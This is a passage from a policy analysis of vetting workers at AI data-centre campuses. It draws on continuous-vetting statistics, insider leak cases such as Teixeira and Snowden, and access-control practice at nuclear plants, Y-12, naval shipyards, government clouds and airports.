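Investigators also cannot detect a decision that someone has not yet made. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, and he later passed two polygraph tests. Katherine Herbig, who studied American spies for a Defense Department research centre, found in 2008 that about two-thirds of those who began spying after 1990 had volunteered. A check for foreign contacts at hiring would have missed any volunteer who had not yet made one.

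Foreign intelligence services also approach people because they hold clearances. In January 2026 DCSA reported that these services were targeting cleared companies through résumés, job offers and requests for expert advice. A cleared technician who mentions an AI campus on a networking site might get an offer of well-paid consulting work, and no government database would record the first few messages.

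### Continuous vetting step by step

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people only at long intervals. According to Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a 2017 guide gave intervals of six years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret. An arrest soon after one reinvestigation could go unnoticed until the next unless somebody reported it. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' cleared staff no longer need periodic reinvestigations. They update their security questionnaire every five years, and continuous vetting is meant to catch what happens in between.

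Suppose a court orders a cleared computer technician to repay $30,000 in gambling debts. The government enrolled the technician in continuous vetting along with the clearance, so software regularly checks their details against outside records. GAO says these records are public and government data and information from individual agencies, and that a date or an event triggers some further checks. The software matches the court order to the technician's name and produces an alert.

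An analyst then checks whether the alert concerns the right person, how serious it is, and whether the technician has already reported the debt, which the rules require. Many alerts end there. If this one doesn't, DCSA opens a follow-up investigation and may ask for bank statements or interview the technician. The government can suspend the technician's access while it decides. Most people who can explain the problem keep their clearances.

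To revoke a contractor employee's clearance, the government must give its reasons in writing. The Defense Department's appeals office reviews that document before the employee has to answer it. The office's director told NISPPAC that it had reviewed 1,024 such documents in a year and rejected 90 for factual or legal errors. If about one in 11 has such errors even after an investigation, an operator should not treat an alert alone as proof of dishonesty. A company that vets its own staff would need a similar review, or it would sometimes remove good technicians.

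Companies with no classified work cannot use the government's system, but they can copy part of it. With an employee's consent, they can buy services that watch for new arrests and debts. They cannot search terrorism files, border-crossing records or banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

### The number of alerts

Jones reports about 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a campus with 500 enrolled staff would have about 23 a year. According to Jamison, the Department of Homeland Security told the September 2026 NISPPAC meeting that 92 per cent of its alerts were low-risk, 6 per cent medium-risk and 2 per cent high-risk, and that reviewing one took 13 days on average. With the same mix, most of the campus's alerts would be low-risk, and it would have a high-risk one about once every two years. This is only a rough guide, because the two agencies must be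 counting different things. The department counted more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, about ten times as many as Jones gives for DCSA's much larger population.

The most useful statistic would be the share of alerts about matters that nobody had reported, since the rest would have come to light anyway. The Performance Accountability Council charts the two groups separately but gives no numbers for either. Jones, citing GAO, reports that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in April–June 2025. By measuring the bars on the council's chart, Jones estimates that alerts about unreported matters peaked near 125,000 in the following quarter and then dropped to about 50,000. Misconduct is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in three months, so a change in the data sources or in how analysts sort alerts is a better explanation.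 The council has not explained the drop.

The rise in follow-up cases from 9,000 to 27,000 in April–June 2026 is likewise not evidence that cleared workers were behaving worse. The council attributes it to an influx of alerts that needed investigation but does not say what produced them. The end of periodic reinvestigations cannot be the cause, because agencies had scheduled only 100 in the previous quarter. A more likely cause is the FBI's Rap Back service, which reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file. DCSA was preparing to enrol contractors in it that spring, and at the September meeting participants asked whether the agency could tell which problems had come from Rap Back, according to ClearanceJobs. If Rap Back is the cause, DCSA is learning of arrests it used to miss faster than it can investigate them.

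Nearly four million people are enrolled, so 27,000 open cases is about one for every 150 people. At that rate, a campus with 500 enrolled staff would have about three people under investigation at any time, and many people in that position keep working. In September, contractors complained that there is no timetable for resolving alerts and that DCSA often contacts the employee before it contacts the company's security officer. DCSA replied that some people are hard to reach and promised better statistics. ClearanceJobs notes that those people may have changed employers or left trusted jobs.

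The late notice is a security problem because an operator that doesn't know about an open case will leave the technician on the night shift, when it could have moved them away from drives and management computers until DCSA resolved the case. Even a clear warning achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some airport workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices.

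### The "Poor" rating

For April–June 2026 the Performance Accountability Council rated its risk management goal, which includes continuous vetting, "Poor", meaning it fell significantly short of its targets or deadlines. The council welcomed the new types of background investigation but said delays in improving continuous vetting were limiting its effectiveness. Jones reports that the council had lowered the rating from "Fair" a quarter earlier because agencies were adopting the system too slowly.

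By the end of June, agencies had enrolled 78 per cent of everyone the federal government vets, up from 74 per cent a quarter earlier. That figure understates enrolment among workers in a classified data hall, because agencies had already enrolled people in national security positions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. Most of the people not yet enrolled are in low-risk jobs or in jobs that affect public trust but not national security. Enrolment in the public trust jobs was only 54 per cent nine months after the deadline for completing it, and agencies are not due to start enrolling people in low-risk jobs until July 2027 at the earliest.

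The delay to the next version of the system matters more for cleared technicians, because each version checks more sources than the last. The council does not expect to move national security staff to the next version until fiscal year 2028, and the move depends on NBIS, a vetting computer system that is already years late.

Even the current version of continuous vetting finds some problems much earlier than a reinvestigation would. Milancy Harris, then the acting defence under secretary for intelligence and security, testified in July 2024 that the department was identifying worrying behaviour "significantly sooner", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026). Harris gave no figures in that statement. The claim is easy to believe for arrests and debts, because weekly or monthly checks will find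 them sooner than checks every six years, but this does not show that continuous vetting finds spies sooner.

### Cleared technical staff who took secrets

Jack Teixeira's job was close to that of a night technician at an AI campus. He maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified material in online chat groups. The Air Force inspector general found that the night shift mainly answered the phones and made sure the air conditioning worked. People on that shift could spend hours alone, and nobody monitored what they printed.

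Teixeira showed warning signs before and after getting the clearance. Teixeira's high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and local police had refused him a firearms permit. Supervisors later saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, told him to stop looking at material unrelated to his job and then caught him doing it again. Some did not report this fully to security officials. The inspector general also found that nobody had told the unit about questions raised during the clearance process. The Defense Department had announced in 2021 that its whole national security workforce was in continuous vetting, but its record checks could not reveal what someone was reading at work. A second person on the rounds, alerts for unusual printing or one supervisor willing to suspend Teixeira's access would probably have stopped the leaks months earlier.

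Edward Snowden, a contractor's systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, could move large numbers of files without attracting attention because moving files was part of his job. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he took 1.5 million documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 had not verified his account of an earlier security violation or looked closely at a trip to India that he had not reported. A better investigation might have delayed the renewal, but it would not clearly have revealed an intention to leak.

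Controls on copying are a more convincing remedy. After the leaks, the NSA said it would require two people for certain systems administration work, the same idea as the two-person rule in the SL5 standard. Reuters reported that the Hawaii site had not yet installed the agency's newer monitoring software because it lacked the network capacity. An AI developer that opens data halls in remote places could easily make the same mistake if it protects its headquarters first.

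Jareh Dalke had money problems, a warning sign that investigators are good at finding. He worked for the NSA as an information systems security designer for less than four weeks in 2022, then tried to sell classified documents to an undercover FBI employee he took for a Russian agent. He told the buyer he had heavy debts, and public records show that he filed for bankruptcy in 2017. But a rule against hiring anyone who has been bankrupt would exclude many honest people. Restricting what new employees can open and print in their first months would have limited what Dalke had to sell without excluding honest applicants.

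In all three cases, the controls that look most useful operate after hiring. But the cases provide little evidence about whether investigators can recognise a planted agent, because none of the three men is known to have been working for a foreign service when he was hired. Snowden gave documents to journalists, Teixeira wanted to impress friends, and Dalke volunteered to spy.

### What leaks by cleared people prove

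Repeated thefts of secrets by people with Top Secret clearances are weak evidence for critics who argue that clearances do not work, because hardly anyone else is in a position to take the secrets. Suppose 1,000 people can enter a site's protected halls, 950 of them cleared and 50 uncleared, and over ten years the site catches two cleared thieves and one uncleared thief. Most of the thieves caught were cleared, but they made up about 0.2% of the cleared people, while the uncleared thief made up 2% of the uncleared people.

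| | Cleared | Uncleared |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 950 | 50 |
| Thieves caught in ten years | 2 | 1 |
| Thieves as a share of the group | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent |

Two-thirds of the thieves held clearances because cleared workers far outnumbered uncleared ones, but an uncleared worker was nearly ten times as likely to be a thief. A count of cleared leakers therefore can't show whether clearances reduce risk unless we also know how many leakers were uncleared and how many people in each group could have leaked.

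The reply does not prove that clearances work either. In the example, catching one more uncleared thief would double that group's rate, and catching none would reduce it to zero. Any real difference might also have a cause other than the clearance, since a cleared worker may have a better-paid job to lose and an uncleared visitor may have an escort. Herbig found that 37 per cent of the spies who began after 1990 had no clearance, which is possible because a spy can work through someone who has one. But nobody knows how many uncleared Americans had a similar opportunity to spy, so we cannot turn the percentage into a rate.

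Base rates also limit what an investigation can achieve. Suppose one in every 1,000 applicants to AI campuses is a spy, and investigators refuse 2 per cent of applicants, which is the share of clearance cases that end unfavourably, according to figures given to NISPPAC. They would refuse 20 of every 1,000 applicants, and at least 19 of those 20 would not be spies. The investigations' value would depend on how often the 20 included the spy. The last column of the table applies this calculation to a campus that hires 500 people from those who pass.

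| Chance that investigators refuse a spy | Spies among those who pass | Chance that a campus of 500 has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 1 in 1,000 | 39 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 1,089 | 37 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1 in 4,900 | 10 per cent |

The middle row may be more accurate for an agent a foreign service has chosen carefully, and the bottom row for someone with obvious debts and undeclared contacts. Supporters of clearances and supporters of company vetting are in effect arguing about which row describes the government's investigators, and how much worse an employer's investigators would do.

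Investigators could catch more spies by refusing more people, but they would also refuse many more honest ones. In a 2003 review of the polygraph, the National Research Council calculated that, among 10,000 employees including ten spies, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. A test lenient enough to fail only about 40 people would miss eight of the spies. Builders and electricians are already scarce, so a campus could not use anything like the stricter test on its whole workforce. It might accept a test closer to that standard for the few people who hold encryption keys.

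### Why the benefit is hard to measure

The closest research concerns ordinary misconduct, not espionage. Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2018) compared US military recruits who enlisted under special waivers despite felony-level criminal records with recruits who had no record. Those with records left the service early at about the same rate and were promoted faster. This is some evidence that an old conviction does not reliably predict misconduct, but the military had chosen the waiver group carefully.

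Spying is so rare that a direct comparison of cleared and uncleared workers would need an enormous number of people. Suppose two in every million uncleared workers spy each year, and clearances halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 2.4 million people in each group for ten years. They would also have to give the uncleared group similar access to secrets, which no government would do for an experiment.

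Existing records have other gaps. People the government refuses to clear never get access, so nobody learns whether they would have abused it. Cleared workers are watched more closely than most people, so more of their misconduct may be detected even if they commit less. Some spies are never caught, and agencies keep some known cases secret.

Agencies could test whether vetting predicts misconduct by studying people who start work before their investigations end. Some of them later fail, and an agency could compare their conduct before that decision with the conduct of colleagues who passed. There would be too few spies to compare, so the agency would have to count common offences, such as bringing in a forbidden phone or looking at files without a reason. Those offences are an imperfect substitute, since a professional spy may follow every minor rule.

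A campus operator will learn very little from its own record. If a site with 500 staff goes ten years without a theft, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,700 workers steals in a given year. That upper limit is still hundreds of times the espionage rates assumed above, and it is valid only if the operator would have noticed a theft.

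## Partly cleared workforces at reactors, weapons plants, shipyards and classified clouds

Nobody can measure how much vetting reduces theft, so an AI campus operator has to learn what it can from other guarded sites. Power reactors, weapons plants, shipyards and airports all depend on many people without clearances. Reactors are the most useful comparison because their owners vet workers themselves, much as the SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to do, although reactor owners do so under federal rules and with the FBI's help.

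### Company vetting at nuclear power plants

An American nuclear power plant usually has 500 to 800 permanent employees, about as many as Meta and Microsoft forecast for their large campuses. Every 18 to 24 months the plant shuts down a reactor for about a month to replace fuel and make repairs that are impossible while it runs. Roughly 1,000 temporary workers arrive for this refuelling outage, including welders, pipefitters, scaffolders and specialists from the reactor's manufacturer. Many then move to another plant.

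Very few workers at nuclear power plants need a security clearance. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56 in the eCFR) requires the plant's owner to decide whether each person is trustworthy and reliable enough for unescorted access. Contractors may carry out the checks, but only the owner can grant access. The rule covers the protected area, the fenced zone around the reactor, and the vital areas inside it, which hold the equipment most important to safety. It also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security through a computer, even from off-site. A similar rule for AI sites would therefore cover researchers who can access model weights from an office.

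The checks start with signed consent and proof of identity, including a valid social security number and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status. The company reads the applicant's full credit history, questions references outside the family and obtains an FBI criminal record check from fingerprints. It also checks the applicant's last three years of work. For the latest year, it must contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it contacts whichever employer the applicant worked for longest in each month. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the company has to confirm the job through another source.

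Every new applicant also takes a standard psychological test, which an ordinary clearance investigation does not include. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores suggest a problem and every applicant for a critical job, such as reactor operator, armed guard or network administrator. The test may identify an unstable applicant, but a calm and well-prepared foreign agent would probably pass.

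The information is valid for only 30 days, so the company has to decide within about a month of collecting it, while a contractor's employee waits 197 days on average for a Secret clearance. The nuclear process is faster partly because it requires three years of work history instead of the ten on the government's clearance form, and no search of counterintelligence files.

The nuclear system is also designed for a different threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) notes that the threat plants must defend against centres on non-state actors. Companies tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the government's terrorist watch list, who has access. This screening could stop a known extremist, but it is much less likely to stop someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A campus that copied the nuclear rules unchanged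 would still need help from counterintelligence agencies.

### Colleagues who must report concerns

The plants rely heavily on workers to notice worrying behaviour in colleagues who already have access. Everyone with unescorted access takes a course on such behaviour, passes an exam, refreshes the training each year and must report what they see. The official who decides on access must reassess anyone a colleague reports, and must suspend that person's access during the inquiry if there is reason to doubt them. Workers must also report their own arrests promptly, and the official reviews the case the same day. By contrast, a company with cleared staff may hear about a DCSA alert only after the employee does.

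Jack Teixeira's supervisors saw warning signs and did not fully report them, so training alone may not be enough. Reporting also works better among permanent staff than in an outage crew, because people who have just met can't tell when a coworker's behavior changes.

A companion section of the eCFR requires each plant to have an insider mitigation programme, with several layers of defence, to guard against vetted workers who become dishonest. At least every 31 days, a manager must approve the list of people allowed into each vital area, and only those who still need to go in may stay on it. An AI campus could easily copy this rule. Without it, a contractor's technician who spent one week in a hall might keep a working badge for years.

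### How a plant absorbs an outage crew

Escorting a whole outage crew would be impractical. If 500 of the 1,000 temporary workers are inside at any time, the plant would need 50 escorts on each shift with ten visitors per escort, or 100 with the limit of five that applies in vital areas. The escorts would have to come from the permanent staff during their busiest month. Vetting the crew in advance is much easier and leaves escorts free for occasional visitors.

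Shared records keep the work manageable. The companies exchange access data through the Personnel Access Data System, according to NEI (2014), a guideline from the industry's trade association. In *Standardizing Nuclear Access Processing and Requirements*, NEI has also tried to make processing the same everywhere, for both temporary workers and plant employees.

A pipefitter who leaves one plant in good standing on 10 April and applies to another on 4 May has been away for less than 30 days, so the second company needs only the pipefitter's consent, a personal history statement and proof of identity. If the pipefitter waits until September, the company must check employment during the gap, but it can do so within five business days of restoring access. It gets another five business days if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing disqualifying. After more than a year away,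 the pipefitter has to repeat the psychological assessment. After three years, the pipefitter has to go through the whole process again.

The records also help plants keep out people whom other plants have rejected. Someone refused access at one plant cannot enter the protected area of any other, even under escort, without first completing the full initial process. A company that discovers something damaging about a worker must, on the same day, tell every other plant where that person has access. AI developers have no comparable register, so a technician whom one developer caught copying files could arrive at another's campus a month later as a vendor's escorted visitor.

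A shared blacklist can ruin an innocent person's career, so the nuclear rule includes some protection. The company must explain a refusal, let the person add information and offer an impartial internal review. The person stays outside until the review ends. If a company suspends someone only because its checks are late, it must not report the suspension as a refusal. Once the checks come back clean, it must remove anything that links the person to the suspension. AI developers would need similar safeguards, and probably legal advice on whether competitors may share such files at all.

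Power plant managers have a strong reason to finish an outage quickly. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in sales each extra day. An idle $50 billion AI campus costs nearly $14 million a day in capital alone, so its managers would be under far more pressure to admit people before their checks were complete.

### Nuclear failures and looser rules

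Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, passed the checks and worked at several nuclear plants in the mid-Atlantic states between 2002 and 2008. Yemeni forces arrested him in 2010 in a sweep of suspected al-Qaeda members. There is no public evidence that he harmed a plant or that a better check at hiring would have found anything.

The most expensive known case happened in Belgium in August 2014, when someone drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the turbine at the Doel 4 reactor. This wrecked the turbine and stopped the reactor for more than four months. The authorities suspected an insider but have never publicly identified one. The operator then added cameras and made people work in pairs in sensitive areas. The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant, much as the chillers and pumps would be outside the guarded core of an AI campus.

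In June 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the American requirement that companies repeat credit checks every five years for most workers and every three for critical ones. The NRC says operating experience has shown that the repeat checks add little, because criminal record updates and colleagues' reports are more effective. This is some evidence against the SL5 Task Force's plan to rescreen everyone every 13 to 18 months. But a plant worker has little to sell to a foreign state, so new debts are probably a more useful warning sign for workers in a data hall that holds model weights.

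Companies that join a federal monitoring service such as Rap Back could also repeat their criminal checks less often. Audits of contractors' vetting would take place every two years instead of every year. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug tests, armed guards and much else, would save the industry and the regulator $45 million to $52 million a year, or only about half a million dollars per operating reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the changes would make attacks more likely to succeed and that their clear purpose is to save reactor owners money.

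The proposal does not appear to be final. In July the commission extended the comment period (NRC, *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor regulation finished under the same presidential order.

The NRC is also cutting its own inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) lists access authorisation among the inspection procedures the NRC is retiring. Routine security inspections at a plant would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. If inspectors check vetting less closely in the remaining inspections, the system will depend more on the companies' honesty, as the SL5 Task Force's scheme already does.

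### Builders beside a running reactor

At the peak, more than 9,000 people worked on two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, next to two that were already running. About 6,000 work at OpenAI's campus in Abilene. In 2021 the NRC let Vogtle's owner postpone full access authorisation for the new units until it was ready to load fuel. Before then, the owner could rely on pre-employment screening and control of the site.

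The NRC now proposes the same milestone for all new reactors, which currently must have the full system in place before any fuel arrives. It argues that unused fuel becomes more dangerous only when operators start loading it into the reactor. The proposal would also let companies escort some construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug and alcohol programme.

The equivalent milestone for an AI campus would be the arrival of the first model weights. Starting vetting at that point would spare thousands of builders from it, but the campus would still need observers and inspections during construction in case a foreign intelligence service had put someone on the crew.

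### Moving the fence at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons and employs several thousand people. Its protected area used to cover about 150 acres, including old buildings that the Energy Department wants to demolish. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 32 No. 16* reported that every cleanup worker would need a top-level clearance unless the boundary moved.

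The site therefore moved the fence, leaving almost 70 acres outside it where demolition crews can work without clearances. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 12* describes six new sections of perimeter with intrusion sensors and upgrades to three existing ones. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12* puts the expected saving at $300 million to $500 million. If each worker costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for 2,000 to 3,300 worker-years, although some of the saving presumably comes from moving lorries and equipment through fewer checks.

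This is good evidence for the guarded core. An agency that protects nuclear weapons material decided that rebuilding its perimeter would cost less than clearing a demolition workforce. But it could move the perimeter only because it no longer needed those buildings for secret work. An AI campus could do the same with an unfinished hall or one whose machines it had already removed, but a hall taking part in a training run would have to stay inside the perimeter.

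Y-12 also kept most of the builders of its new Uranium Processing Facility in a separate construction area, outside the protected area. It is hard to tell how much time this saved. GAO found that overruns on the weapons agency's major projects had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and that two buildings at this facility accounted for most of the total, but those figures do not isolate the effect of clearances. Waiting for clearances would have been expensive, since employers would pay about $67,000 in wages for each worker waiting for a Top Secret clearance, or $6.7 million for a crew of 100.

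Separation fails if classified items leave the site with the waste. Roy Lynn Oakley, a labourer on the demolition of an old uranium enrichment plant elsewhere in Oak Ridge, took pieces of classified equipment and tried to sell them to a man he believed was a French agent but who worked for the FBI. Oakley received a six-year sentence. Waste contractors at an AI campus would have a similar opportunity with discarded drives and server trays.

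A fence is also only effective if people respond to its alarms. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the wall of its uranium storage building. Guards had grown used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

### Mixed crews at naval shipyards

The four government-owned naval shipyards employ about 37,000 civilians, and the two private yards that build nuclear-powered ships employ around 50,000 people. The navy allows only US citizens with a need-to-know to see information about its nuclear propulsion systems, even when the information is unclassified, so many jobs at these yards are open only to citizens. Jobs that involve classified information also require a clearance, often Secret.

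A citizenship check takes minutes, so the main drawback of requiring citizenship is the number of good welders and electricians it excludes. Clearances take longer. Workers at the government yards are federal employees, and across the government a moderate-risk vetting case took 92 days in late 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Most federal workers start work before their case is finished, on a preliminary determination.

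Steel bulkheads divide a ship into compartments, which helps keep people apart. A yard can lock the radio room and cover sensitive equipment while uncleared welders repair a tank two decks below. Shipyard employees, outside contractors and the ship's own sailors often work on the same vessel, and the sailors can guard the spaces they know best. On an AI campus, the developer's engineers could watch their own racks while a contractor worked nearby, but they would need locked cages or separate rooms to match the separation built into a ship.

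Citizenship rules and locked compartments do little to stop a worker who wants to do damage. In May 2012 Casey Fury, a civilian painter and sandblaster at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, set fire to the submarine USS Miami because he wanted to leave work early. The navy first estimated the damage at about $450 million and eventually scrapped the submarine. Fury had permission to be on board, and no foreign service had recruited him. The psychological testing used at nuclear plants might have revealed his anxiety, but it would also have flagged many people who never harm anyone. Data hall operators would do better to spend money on fire detection and regular patrols than on trying to predict who might start a fire.

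### Staff at government clouds

Cloud companies run the closest equivalents to a protected AI campus, but they publish very little about who works there. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has separate groups of data centres for Secret and Top Secret data. A third group, GovCloud, is for sensitive but unclassified work, and AWS says that US citizens on US soil operate it. When advertising for technicians at classified sites, AWS often asks for a current Top Secret clearance, access to sensitive compartmented information and a polygraph test, so it doesn't have to wait for new hires to be cleared.

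AWS does not publish how many people work in these halls, how many visitors they escort or how they handle a repair that needs an uncleared specialist. The best-known failure at a government cloud is Microsoft's use of digital escorts, which became public through journalists rather than the company's own reports. Competitors may have had similar problems that remain secret, or they may have had none.

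In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, about 20 times the power supply of the NSA's data centre in Utah. Construction was due to start in 2026, so most of the capacity is probably unfinished and the plan does not yet offer any experience of running classified halls on this scale.

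Amazon should be able to find the permanent staff. At 500 people per gigawatt, it would need about 650, or somewhat more if it spreads the capacity over many sites. Those who work only on GovCloud would not need clearances. The total is small compared with the several hundred thousand contractors who already have access to classified information. Construction will be harder, because the classified halls must meet government building standards and Amazon must compete with commercial data centres for electricians.

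If Amazon succeeds, it will show that a private company can staff a gigawatt of secure computing, but it will not solve the sponsorship problem for a developer with no government customer.

### Airports that issued badges too early

American airports vet far more people than the other sites do, with roughly 1.8 million workers holding badges. The airport operator and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) share responsibility for checking them. The operator issues the badge, and the TSA assesses whether the worker is a security threat. Roth (2016), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that both must do their checks before a worker receives unescorted access to secure areas.

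The inspector general's office reported on 4 November 2026 that airports had not always waited for TSA to finish assessing workers before giving them badges. The failures affected about 20 airports, according to Newhouse. Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026), a blog's summary of the redacted report, describes one case in which an airport gave a worker a badge on 27 November 2023, before TSA had finished its assessment. TSA sent a "Do Not Issue" notice on 13 December. In February 2024 it made a preliminary finding that the worker was ineligible because it could not verify their right to work in the United States, and in March it rejected the worker's additional documents. The airport did not cancel the badge until 24 May, more than five months after the first notice.

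The auditors criticized the airport for ignoring a clear instruction and TSA for not checking whether it had complied. They did not find that this worker had committed a crime or was a confirmed threat. They examined 4,658 inspection records from fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and found that TSA had not consistently carried out the required follow-up inspections. Some violations lasted as long as 1,082 days. Six operators received counselling, warnings or requests for a corrective plan. TSA took no action in 19 other instances involving 14 operators, and nobody paid a fine.

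The auditors compared 457 applicants' records at five airports with TSA's system and found discrepancies. In one case, the airport had requested access to a restricted area, but TSA's system recorded a request for access to a public area. The auditors also found that some workers were missing from the service that reports new arrests.

Bureaucracy Times' *Fifteen Years of Airport Security Warnings, Reforms, and Familiar Failures at TSA* (2026) traces similar warnings back to 2011 and lists reforms in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2022. A regulator can know about a weakness for years and still leave it in place. Federal rules can make company vetting trustworthy only if somebody inspects the companies and punishes those that let workers in before their vetting is finished.

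An AI campus could easily have the same problem, because its developer, landlord and contractors may all help decide who gets in. If one company does the vetting and another controls the doors, the second may not act promptly on a refusal. The safest arrangement is a door system that rejects each badge until it receives approval for the holder, and cancels the badge automatically if that approval lapses.

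Workers with properly issued badges still need to be searched. In 2014 prosecutors charged a baggage handler at Atlanta's airport with using an employee entrance to bring in guns, which an accomplice then carried on flights to New York. Workers there did not have to go through the passenger checkpoint. Technicians leaving a data hall with a bag should have to open it, whatever their clearance.

### How the cases compare with an AI campus

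The table covers all five kinds of site. The time and cost figures measure different things, so they show the scale of each problem but not which site is cheapest.

| Site | Workers | Rule for unescorted access | People who do not meet it | Time or cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | 500–800 permanent; about 1,000 more in an outage | Company vetting under federal rules | Escorted, unless another plant has rejected them | Decision within about a month of the checks | Sabotaged turbine at Doel, 2014 |
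| Y-12 weapons plant | Several thousand | Clearance for the protected area | Work outside a smaller fence | Saving of $300–500 million | Activists' break-in, 2012 |
| Naval shipyards | About 37,000 at the four government yards | Citizenship for many jobs; clearance for classified work | Kept out of sensitive compartments | 92 days for a typical federal Secret-level case | USS Miami fire, 2012 |
| Government clouds | Not public | Clearance at classified sites; citizenship at GovCloud | Not public | Up to $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts | Microsoft's digital escorts |
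| Airports | About 1.8 million nationally | Checks by TSA and the airport | Escorted | Violations lasted up to 1,082 days | Badges issued before vetting ended |

A gigawatt campus is most like a nuclear plant in its size and reliance on outside specialists. Its workload is steadier, because computers fail every day, whereas a nuclear plant's refuelling crew arrives all at once, so a vendor could assign the same few specialists to a campus for years. The campus staff would then have time to get to know them. But the campus lacks a law that requires vetting, a regulator that inspects it, routine access to FBI records and a register of people whom other developers have turned away. Congress could provide all of these without giving anyone a clearance, since most nuclear workers never see classified information.

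A nuclear plant and a data hall differ most in what a dishonest worker could take. A reactor's fuel assembly can weigh more than half a tonne, and a used one gives off enough radiation to kill anyone who stands beside it without shielding. In a data hall, a thief could carry out a model checkpoint on drives that fit in a bag. One escort is therefore enough for a group of visitors at a nuclear plant, but not in a data hall.

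Y-12 and the shipyards protect objects that stay in known places, so they can set fixed boundaries around them. An AI campus can do the same for pumps, generators and halls under construction. This is harder for the servers, because a large training run may spread the model across every hall, and software can move a copy to another hall in an afternoon. The boundary would have to change whenever the weights moved, and security staff would need to know about each move before technicians without the right approval next entered that hall.
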